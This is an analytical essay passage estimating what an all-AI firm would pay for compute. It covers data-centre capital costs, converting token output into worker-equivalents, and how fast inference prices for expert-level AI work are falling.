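Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta dominate the purchases. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by the four in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. For the full year, Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The full-year total would buy about 15 gigawatts if all of it went into Rubin data centres at Bernstein's price. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also rents out AI chips, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

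The buyers used to pay for this out of their profits, but most of them no longer can. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, and they have turned to borrowing and selling securities. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the three companies, along with Microsoft and Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet has also announced securities sales of $85 billion, and Meta $95 billion.

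OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so they commit to long contracts more than to buildings. World Journal puts the infrastructure contracts of companies like these in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and suggests that new limits on construction could shrink or cancel some of them. The best-documented commitment is at a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI can't pay, out of the $118 billion Nvidia could owe across all its guarantees. OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is reportedly struggling to reach even that. Anthropic rents from SpaceX on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, so it can change its plans much more easily.

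Smaller companies that rent out chips pay the most to borrow. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yield about 18%, while the American government borrows for ten years at 4.93%. Banks are preparing a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured on its chips and tied to a contract with Meta. Waters thinks the banks are in effect lending against Meta's credit.

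### What a gigawatt costs per year

Borrowing costs matter because compute is mostly a capital expense. Suppose a firm buys equipment for a price *P*. During the year the equipment loses a fraction *d* of its value, which costs the firm *d* × *P*. The firm has also tied up *P* for a year, and at an interest rate *r* that costs it another *r* × *P*, whether it borrowed the money or could have invested it elsewhere. With running costs added, the formula is:

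annual cost = *P* × (*r* + *d*) + power + operation

The table applies this to Bernstein's gigawatt. It assumes an interest rate of 8%, equipment that lasts six years, a building that lasts 20, and $0.5 billion a year for upkeep, staff and taxes.

| | Price ($bn) | Interest + depreciation | Cost per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 32.3 | 8% + 16.7% | 7.97 |
| Land, building, electrical and mechanical plant | 15.0 | 8% + 5% | 1.95 |
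| Electricity | | | 1.30 |
| Upkeep, staff and taxes | | | 0.50 |
| Total | 47.3 | | 11.72 |

The yearly charges of 24.7% and 13% are close to the 24% and 13% in Epoch AI's cost model, in which a gigawatt of Blackwell servers costs $8.5 billion a year.

A firm would therefore need about $11.7 billion in revenue from each gigawatt every year just to pay for the compute. With about 256,000 processors on the site, this comes to roughly $5.20 per chip per hour if none ever stands idle. In early December the older B200 chip rented for $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months before, according to CFi.CN. Some of the difference between that rent and $5.20 pays for idle time and the owner's profit, but a good part of it is probably a premium for scarcity. Huang, whose company sells the chips, claims that a gigawatt can bring in $40 billion a year, more than three times what it costs.

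Electricity makes up only 11% of the total cost, even though Bernstein assumes a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price would make compute 11% more expensive. But a finished one-gigawatt data center that waited a year for its grid connection would waste nearly $10 billion in interest and depreciation, which is why developers care much more about getting power early than about getting it cheaply.

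The result depends much more on the other assumptions. A firm that borrowed at CoreWeave's 18% would pay $16.5 billion a year for the same gigawatt, about 40% more. If the equipment lasted three years instead of six, the bill would be $17.1 billion. The result of Epoch's model also varies with equipment life, from $7 billion for seven years to $13 billion for three.

Nobody knows the right lifetime for a chip, because it depends more on what replaces the chip than on when it breaks. If Rubin really makes tokens at a tenth of Blackwell's cost, a Blackwell chip should lose most of its value once Rubin is plentiful. But during the 2026 shortage, owners of four-year-old chips raised their rental prices. An all-AI firm that bought its compute before such a shortage would have very cheap staff for a while, but buying at the peak could leave it with expensive staff for years.

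### When the buyer is large enough to move the price

A firm that rents a thousand B200s at $8.92 an hour each pays $78 million a year. That is a lot of AI labour for most companies, but a thousand chips are only about 0.03% of the Blackwells in place at the end of 2025, so the firm's own demand would barely affect the market. Demand from other buyers could still raise its rent by 40% in three months, and at times the firm might struggle to rent any chips at all. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters of chips as very hard to find in 2026.

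Compute gets cheaper at first as a firm grows. Until November, SpaceX charged small renters $15 to $15.50 per hour for a Blackwell chip, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. It then cut the price for small renters to about what large customers paid.

A firm growing to the size Patel has in mind would make compute more expensive. He imagines Google spending $100 billion a year to run mega-Sundar. At $11.7 billion a year per gigawatt, that pays for about 8.5 gigawatts, which would cost roughly $400 billion to build. That is more than half of the total the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026. All the AI compute in the world draws only tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An order that large would raise the price of memory, chips and sites that already have power.

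How much the price rises depends on how readily supply responds. Economists measure this by the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. If other buyers don't cut back, a firm that adds a share *s* to total demand raises the price by about *s* divided by the elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 over one year, a reasonable guess given that sites take a year or more to build. A firm that adds 0.1% to demand would then raise the price by about 0.2%, while one that adds 10% would raise it by about 20% and pay the higher price on everything it buys that year. In practice other buyers would cut back, so the increase would be smaller.

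There is also some evidence that a single customer's departure can lower prices. In November Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53, as Parekh recounts. But Anthropic's departure doesn't explain the whole discount. SpaceX was also expecting a wave of Rubin chips in 2027, and new American rules against Chinese firms using advanced chips in South-East Asia were likely to send more capacity to the United States.

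Large buyers try to protect themselves with long commitments. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. In April, some companies were paying more than the current rental price to secure chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Such contracts fix the price, but the buyer has to pay even if it has no work for the chips. By December, some AI companies had rented more than they could use and were trying to resell the excess.

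A firm can also wait for supply to grow. If the world's compute capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, an order equal to 10% of this year's capacity would be only 3% of next year's. The same growth rate suggests a limit on how fast a firm can expand. A firm that starts with 0.1% of the world's compute and grows tenfold a year would hold 10% after a little over four years and need all of it about two years later. After that, it could grow only as fast as the supply. Supply growth may also slow, because it depends on the four companies' annual spending, which rose from about $410 billion in 2025 to about $730 billion in 2026. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring their spending to $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output.

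AIs that could do anything a person can would presumably help expand the supply of compute. They could design better chips, plan sites and prepare permit applications, and with capable robots they could also do the building. Supply might then grow faster than it does today, but some delays would remain, because new chip factories and power lines take time to build even with very capable builders, and officials would still decide who may build where.

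The same assumption creates another difficulty for Patel's firm. If a copy of Jeff Dean earned far more than its compute cost, every company that could run one would want more, and they would all bid for the same chips. Chip rents would rise until an additional copy earned little more than it cost to run. The firm might still grow very large, but much of the profit would go to whoever already owned the chips and the powered sites.

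## How many workers a given amount of compute can run

A firm that has paid for its chips still needs to know how many employees they amount to. The usual way to find out is a single division:

worker-equivalents = tokens produced per day / tokens needed for one person's working day

A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity needed to do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. If a company's chips produce a trillion tokens a day and a day of some job takes a million tokens, the company has a million worker-equivalents for that job. 100,000 agents that each work ten times as fast as a person also count as a million worker-equivalents.

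Outsiders can estimate the top of this fraction to within about a factor of ten from a company's chips or its traffic. The bottom is much harder to estimate, because the amount of human work that a token of AI output matches varies by task. A person translates perhaps 400 words in an hour, which a model can write in under 1,000 tokens, but a model can use a million tokens to fix a bug that takes a programmer an hour.

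### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this formula to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. It inferred from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day, given that much of their capacity goes unused. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion of its weights for each token. Each weight takes two calculations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion calculations, and the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

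An estimate based on traffic was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and other companies' software would add another 4 trillion if it used a quarter as many. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips would supply 80 million workers. If Epoch had used typing speed instead, at about 52 words a minute, the same chips would have supplied 570 million. Epoch chose thinking speed because people think far more than they write.

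Its other measure came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have enough compute for 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

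An interval that spans a factor of 750 can still answer some questions. At the highest token use in METR's range, enough AI workers to match Google's 200,000 employees would need 1.6 trillion tokens a day, about 8% of what Epoch thought OpenAI produced. Epoch's median is also more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. So a shortage of compute probably wouldn't prevent an all-AI firm from reaching the size of a large company, provided its work resembles METR's tasks.

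However, Epoch's calculation of the 19 trillion from chips doesn't separate the tokens a model reads from those it writes. Epoch checked its result against the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported, but it wrote in May 2026 that Google's count very likely includes tokens its models read. Epoch assumed there that Google's models read eight tokens for each one they write. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's 19 trillion, its models would have been writing only about 2 trillion a day. The estimate based on the METR tasks would then be 260,000 to 2.6 million workers, a tenth of the earlier range.

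### Counting from brains and training runs

An older method compares chips with the human brain. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are enough to match what a brain does, given the right software. A brain running all day at that rate would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. OpenAI's 10²⁵ would therefore run only about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. (Epoch calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

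The number is so small because the brain method allots each worker a lot of compute, 10¹⁵ calculations a second. With that much, GPT-5 could generate between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second by Epoch's figures, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight. Either today's models produce a thought with several hundred times fewer calculations than a brain does, or most of the brain's calculations are for things other than verbal thought, such as seeing, moving and keeping a body alive.

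For Patel's question, the brain method deserves more weight than it usually gets. Token counts come from work that current models can already do, and nobody knows whether a system that could do everything a person can would run on as little compute. If it needed as much calculation as a brain, the chips that Epoch estimates could run 7 million workers would run fewer than Google employs. The 10¹⁵ figure for the brain is very uncertain, and cutting it to 10¹⁴ would multiply the workforce by ten.

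Other forecasters have started from training compute, because the computers used for a large training run can run many copies of the model afterwards. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over 115 days, which implies chips that perform 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. If each token takes 10¹² calculations, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies running at ten tokens a second. Each copy would generate 288,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, close to Epoch's figure for human thought.

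Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation of models. Suppose a new model has ten times as many weights and learns from ten times as much text. Training it takes a hundred times as much compute, but running it takes only ten times as much per token, so the computers that trained it can run ten times as many copies. This would give 3 million copies of the next model and 30 million of the one after.

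But a copy that writes at the speed of human thought doesn't necessarily get as much done as a human worker. A model can make up for weaker judgment by thinking longer, trying several approaches and discarding the bad ones. The first system that can do an expert's job might need a hundred times as many tokens as the expert's own thinking would amount to, in which case 3 million copies would do the work of 30,000 experts. The workforce could start small and grow quickly as developers got models to do the same work with fewer tokens.

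### The world's chips

The same division can be done for the whole world, using the capacity of the Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025. Those chips can produce 6 billion output tokens a second, or 518 trillion a day, with medium contexts (25,000 input tokens), and 500 million a second, or 43 trillion a day, with long ones (128,000 input tokens).

| Tokens in one person's day | Workers, medium contexts (518 trillion a day) | Workers, long contexts (43 trillion a day) |
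|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (thinking speed) | 2.2 billion | 180 million |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low) | 650 million | 54 million |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high) | 65 million | 5.4 million |

Real agents fall between the two columns. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. The average agent request used 48,282 tokens and the average coding request used 61,007, compared with 9,477 for everything else. Interpolating between Epoch's figures suggests a capacity of around 2 billion output tokens a second for requests of that length. That is about 170 trillion tokens a day, enough for between 22 million and 216 million workers on METR's tasks.

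These totals are probably too high, for several reasons. They assume that no chips are used for training, whereas Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used only about 44% of its compute for inference. They are also based on Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion weights per token. If GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion, each of its tokens needs roughly 1.6 to 9 times as much calculation. Correcting for both reduces the medium-context range from 65 to 650 million workers to between 3 and 180 million. The totals also assume that Kimi needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, and that the workers do software tasks.

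The totals could also be too low, because they leave out the roughly 60% of the world's AI compute that other chips supplied, everything installed since, and the compute saved by reusing caches, which matters most in the long-context column.

### What a day of work uses in practice

Measurements of real tasks vary even more than the estimates. Clerical work takes the least compute. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) gave 14 routine office tasks to two versions of GPT-5.6, each at a low and a high reasoning setting. The median run made 16 or 17 tool calls, read between 22,600 and 28,100 tokens, and wrote between 480 and 940. The extra reasoning at the high setting did not change the decisions.

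The paper's cost figures don't include human times, but if each task takes a clerk five minutes, a clerk would do 96 in an eight-hour day. To do the same work, a model would write between 46,000 and 90,000 tokens and read about 2.2 to 2.7 million. That is apparently less writing than Epoch's figure of 240,000 tokens for human thought, perhaps because the instructions already contain most of the thinking.

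Research engineering takes much more compute. METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, gave agents and human experts eight hours per attempt. In an average run, the agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000, according to figures from the RE-Bench paper quoted in Milkweed's *Compute as People*. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that, in coding more generally, an agent working through a problem with tools uses far more tokens than a model that answers a coding question in one go or discusses it in a chat.

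Counting only written tokens understates the difference in token use between clerical work and research. RE-Bench runs involved writing five to eleven times as many tokens as the clerk's day, and reading more than ten times as many. With reading included, Epoch's medium-context capacity is about 13.5 quadrillion tokens a day, enough for the daily work of 5 or 6 billion clerks or about 460 million research engineers.

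Actual use is far below this ceiling. According to one count that Epoch AI cites, the world's providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. If all those tokens had gone into research engineering at RE-Bench's rate, they would have done the work of 15 million people, but much of the traffic was chat and search summaries.

Office records are harder to turn into worker-equivalents because people are doing some of the work. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, used just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or nearly 240 million per working day over 21 days. (This is Dylan Patel, not the author of the essay on automated firms.) If all of this use had the same ratio as the firm's coding work, about 300 tokens read for each one written, only about 800,000 of the daily tokens would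 be output. More than 90% of the input was text the provider had already processed and could reuse with little extra computation.

Nishball and colleagues also say that a few dollars' worth of tokens can now finish tasks that used to take tens of person-hours. If, for example, $5 of tokens replaces 20 hours of work, then at their average price of about $1 per million, a person's eight-hour day would take only 2 million tokens. SemiAnalysis staff use more than a hundred times that. It seems far more likely that the firm's best examples are much more efficient than its ordinary use than that each employee gets the output of a hundred analysts. An all-AI firm should therefore probably plan on ordinary use.

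### Why estimates near 7 million don't agree

Two other estimates are close to Epoch's 7 million, but they cover the whole world rather than one company. Milkweed notes that tasks that take a person about 13 hours cost $80 in tokens, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so the chip does an hour of human work in half an hour. The world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people, which is under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers.

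Token prices include profit, so Milkweed's method underestimates how much work a chip does per hour. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in early 2026. If only 30 cents of each dollar of revenue paid for chips, they would do over three times as much work per hour as the method implies.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, from March 2026, defines a worker as an agent that generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It counts the equivalent of 3.6 million H200 chips available for inference. Eight chips together can generate 3,000 tokens a second. The paper keeps half of that capacity free for busy periods, which leaves enough for 15 agents per eight chips, or 6.8 million workers in total. A cross-check based on AI companies' revenue gives about 8 million, and one based on the available electricity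 gives about 15 million.

Both estimates count workers working at the same time. Epoch divides a full day of machine output by an eight-hour human workday, so a chip running all day counts as three shifts. Converting every estimate to that basis and dividing by the number of chips makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | What one worker uses | Workers | Workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison, OpenAI | 10¹⁵ calculations a second | 350,000 | 0.7 |
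| Epoch AI, OpenAI | 0.24 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million | 15 |
| Milkweed, world | Half an H100 | 24 million | 6 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, world | 100 tokens a second | 20 million | 6 |
| Blackwells, long contexts | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 5 to 54 million | 2 to 16 |
| Blackwells, medium contexts | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 65 to 650 million | 19 to 190 |

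Part of the remaining spread reflects better hardware, since a Blackwell does several times the work of an H100, but most of it comes from the assumptions behind the estimates. Going from medium to long contexts cuts the workforce by a factor of 12, the two ends of METR's range differ by a factor of 10, and model size can account for another factor of 9. If all these assumptions push in the same direction, they can change the estimate a thousandfold, even with no factual errors.

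An AI worker may also work at a different speed from a person. At 100 tokens a second, an agent would need between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours for a METR task that takes a person an hour, so it could do the work of anywhere from a third of a person to three and a half people. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* claims 10 to 100 times a person's output on code and documents, but no advantage where an agent has to click through old desktop software. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock.

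Forecasts also differ on how firms will use better technology. Milkweed expects inference to become at least ten times cheaper each year, which would raise the AI workforce from 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 to 100% in 2027. The March 2026 estimate is only 12.5 million workers in 2027, rising to 1.4 billion in 2030. This assumes developers will use their efficiency gains to make models smarter first. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. A firm with a fixed supply of chips also has to choose between running more capable workers and running more of them.

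### Workers who can do only part of the job

AIs can't do everything people do, so these numbers don't show how many employees AI could replace. The estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people in 2025, because GPT-5 couldn't have done some of their tasks however many tokens it used.

Epoch AI accepts this and says that its number applies only to tasks AIs can already perform. It argues that the calculation will become more meaningful as the range of such tasks grows. Eventually the number may be a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since AIs will also do things that no person could. Epoch adds that the number matters before then, because AIs are usually much cheaper than people on the tasks they can do.

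This answer is only partly convincing. METR's figures of 100,000 to 1 million tokens describe tasks that GPT-5 could handle. The tasks AIs learn to do next will presumably be harder, and may take many more tokens for each hour of human work. A given amount of compute could therefore run fewer workers as those workers became more capable. Failures also increase the number of tokens needed. If half of an agent's attempts fail, each usable result takes at least twice as many tokens, plus whatever is needed to check which attempts succeeded.

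Epoch's answer also works better for the economy as a whole than for an all-AI firm. In an ordinary company, people can do whatever the agents can't. If agents handle 90% of the work, 7 million worker-equivalents need about 780,000 people alongside them, and the company still gets a large boost. An all-AI firm has nobody to do the remaining 10%, and more of one skill can't replace another that is missing. If its agents can write software but can't negotiate with suppliers, adding a million worker-equivalents of programming won't help it negotiate.

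## What it costs to run AI work at the level of top experts

Even if the AIs have every skill the firm needs, the firm still has to pay for every hour they work. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel puts the cost of another Jeff Dean at pennies. In October 2026, the providers of the models tested in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) charged between $0.40 and $50 per million output tokens. At the highest price, a penny buys 200 tokens, about a long paragraph. At the lowest, it buys 25,000, about the length of a master's thesis, which is still only a small amount of work from an AI Jeff Dean.

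Patel is more convincing when he equates the cost of a role with the compute it uses. He expects the most expensive roles to be those in which extra thinking improves results, such as the chief executive's. The cost of running a copy of a top performer therefore depends on how much compute that level of performance requires, and the essay gives no estimate for an engineer.

### Tokens, attempts and finished work

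The price a firm pays for tokens is a poor guide to the price of the finished work it sells. *RobotWorld* (2026) tested five models on the same 84 tasks, in which an agent has to operate a robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each used a little over 900 million tokens. At list prices, Astra's attempts cost $9,913, or $118 per task, and DeepSeek's cost $34, or 41 cents per task.

Cost also depends on the type of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents that run on the open model Kimi K3. At the low thinking setting, 90% of the tokens were input that the provider had already processed, and these made up 27% of the cost. Output was only 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

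These are prices for attempts, including the ones that fail. What a firm needs to know is the cost of a piece of work it can use:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose a programming job would take an engineer four hours at $120 an hour, or $480. Suppose also that an agent's attempt costs $6 and succeeds 60% of the time, and that an engineer needs half an hour to check the result. The table shows what happens when the firm changes one thing at a time.

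| | Attempt | Check | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6 | $60 | 60% | $110 |
| Tokens become ten times cheaper | $0.60 | $60 | 60% | $101 |
| The agent thinks for twice as long and does better | $12 | $60 | 90% | $80 |
| Another AI does the checking | $6 | $4 | 60% | $17 |

The agent costs less than the engineer in every row, but cheaper tokens would barely reduce its cost further, because most of the money pays for the engineer's half-hour of checking. An all-AI firm has no engineer, so it depends on cheap AI checks, which are useful only if they catch the failures. If the AI checker misses one failure in ten, about one in sixteen of the jobs the firm delivers will be faulty. Copies of a model also tend to miss one another's mistakes, as described earlier.

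The formula is also optimistic because it treats each attempt as independent. If a model can't do some jobs at all, the firm can pay for any number of attempts at them without getting a result.

When checking an AI's work is expensive, paying for better attempts often saves money. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given the original report of one software bug fixed it 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% of the time at high effort. The high-effort attempt could cost twice as much and still be cheaper per success, even if checking were free. More structured descriptions of the same bug also raised the success rate above 99%, though someone has to write them.

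Checking costs also shrink the advantage of cheap models. If checking were free in *RobotWorld*, DeepSeek would be the better buy even if it succeeded only 1/287 as often as Astra. If each attempt cost $50 to check, DeepSeek would have to succeed about 30% as often to remain the better buy.

### Why longer tasks may cost more per hour

METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks how much of that growth came just from developers spending more money.

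He divides the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate he can compare with a wage. If models manage tasks three times as long each year and the cost of a task also triples, AI labour stays equally competitive with human labour. If the cost grows faster, fewer and fewer employers would pay for the newest abilities.

METR charted the length of task that several models could complete at different levels of spending, alongside human engineers at about $120 an hour. Ord finds from the chart that each model is cheapest at a particular task length. The lowest rates ranged from 40 cents per hour of human work for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Rates were much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an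 hour and a half, the limit of its ability. It fails half of those tasks, so a success costs $700 per hour of human work, excluding the cost of checking it.

Ord thinks this has a lot to do with reinforcement learning, the training by reward that made recent models much better at long tasks. He thinks it helps largely by teaching a model to make good use of more thinking, which the customer pays for each time the model is used.

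If Ord is right, Patel's argument about copying is weaker, because copies share only the cost of training. Adding copies makes each AI engineer cheaper if its brilliance comes from training, but not if it comes from thinking for a very long time about every problem, because every copy has to do that thinking itself.

Ord described his result as weak evidence of a noisy trend in an online discussion the following February (Tremlett and Ord 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). He had only a handful of models, and he suspects that the costs for OpenAI's were estimates that should be several times lower. Ben West, in the same discussion, doubts that a job twice as long is worth only twice as much. His doubt is reasonable, since companies pay a senior engineer more per hour than a junior one, largely because the senior engineer can take on bigger jobs.

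Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly to Ord. It accepts that harder tasks need more inference, but points out that the models in his data were all among the best available when they came out, so the data can't show how quickly an ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months.

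Epoch says costs are falling because developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and teach models to reason more briefly, and because chips keep improving. It estimates very roughly that a fixed level of ability gets five to ten times cheaper each year. At ten times a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch also cautions that the price of real work may fall more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score, because small models that imitate large ones seem to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It adds that models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents.

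A firm that insists on the best agent available this month pays something like Ord's prices, while one content with last year's best pays Epoch's. Jeff Dean's ability is a fixed target, so on Epoch's trend his AI equivalent would become cheap within a few years of first appearing. But by then competitors could be running something better, and a firm that wanted to keep up would have to go on paying for the newest models.

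### How fast the price of ability is falling

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds both trends in the same data. It combines archived token prices with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, which cover science questions, competition mathematics and software bugs. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Both can happen at once because a record score may need a hundred times as many tokens, even as each token gets ten times cheaper.

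Epoch AI's earlier *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported larger falls, based on a study of the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. That study ignored how many tokens a model uses, so it made models that think at length look cheaper than they are. In 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of completing tasks and found that it had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Epoch AI presented this result in September under the headline that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

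*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline, with the price per token for a given level of ability falling by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu estimated the ability of hundreds of models from their benchmark scores, then used 21,024 list prices to calculate the change.

| Study | What it measures | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a given benchmark score | 9 to 900 times, depending on the score |
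| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark to reach a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman, 2026 | Lowest cost of completing a task | About 13 times |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at a given ability | About 1.7 times |

Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages over all models on sale, including ones no sensible buyer would choose, whereas the others mostly follow the cheapest model that is good enough. A firm that shops around cares about the price of that cheapest model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cheapest capable models in Zhu's own data got only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per year. His index also leaves out any savings from models that need fewer tokens. He couldn't establish any fall in the cost per completed task, but he had token counts from only one point in time and for few of the models that Emberson and Roodman used.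 He says his data can't test their result.

Zhu also found that prices of existing models hardly moved. Half of the fall in his main index came in two months of 2025, when new models went on sale. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026, though his data end before that autumn's price cuts. So a firm can't count on its costs falling steadily, and to benefit from most of the fall it has to replace its staff with a newer model and repeat its testing.

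All of these studies rely on benchmarks, and some benchmark questions have probably leaked into the text that models learn from. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his scale. When he removed those six, the models' ranking hardly changed, but one of his estimates of the annual fall went from 53% to 30%. The evidence is thinnest for the kind of work an all-AI firm would do. Gundlach and his colleagues had only 13 data points for the software benchmark, and their margin of error includes the possibility of no fall.

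They attribute a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and smaller improvements to better chips and competition. Hardware and the software that runs it may have contributed more since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much agent work.

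How soon it would pay to copy a top expert depends heavily on how fast the cost of running AI falls. If the first AI as good as Jeff Dean cost ten times as much as he does, it would match his cost in 11 months at Emberson and Roodman's rate. It would take 17 months if the cost fell fivefold each year, and four and a half years at Zhu's rate.

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* uses the same tenfold premium to estimate how many expert-level workers a leading AI company could run at first. It assumes the company has $15 million worth of compute an hour and a top expert costs $300 an hour, so each AI expert costs $3,000 an hour. The company could therefore run 5,000 at a time. Since they work about four times as many hours as people do, they are worth 20,000 human experts. Earlier forecasts had put the number in the tens or hundreds of millions. If efficiency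 improved fiftyfold a year, the company would have the equivalent of a million human experts after a year. The author later suggested that the scarcity might last three months or less, because the AIs would speed up the research that makes them cheaper.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

Heavy users of today's best agents already use inference that costs as much as a salary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over a year of 240 working days, that comes to $144,000 for the median researcher and nearly $1.7 million for the one at the 90th percentile. The median was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, according to the chart that Willison (2026) describes.

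OpenAI calculated these figures at the prices it charges customers, and its own costs are lower. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that $10 of inference capacity can now bring in $50 of revenue. If that ratio held for OpenAI, the median researcher would be using about $120 of capacity a day. An all-AI firm that rented its models from another company would pay the full price.

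Spending of $600 a day per researcher is hard to reconcile with the token counts behind earlier estimates of the AI workforce. At $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5's price at launch, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens it used per hour of human work cost $1 to $10. At those rates, $600 would buy a researcher 60 to 600 hours of human work a day, and nobody at OpenAI claims anything like that. The newest models cost more per token, research is harder than METR's tasks, and researchers who don't personally pay for their agents will sometimes start one that isn't worth the money.

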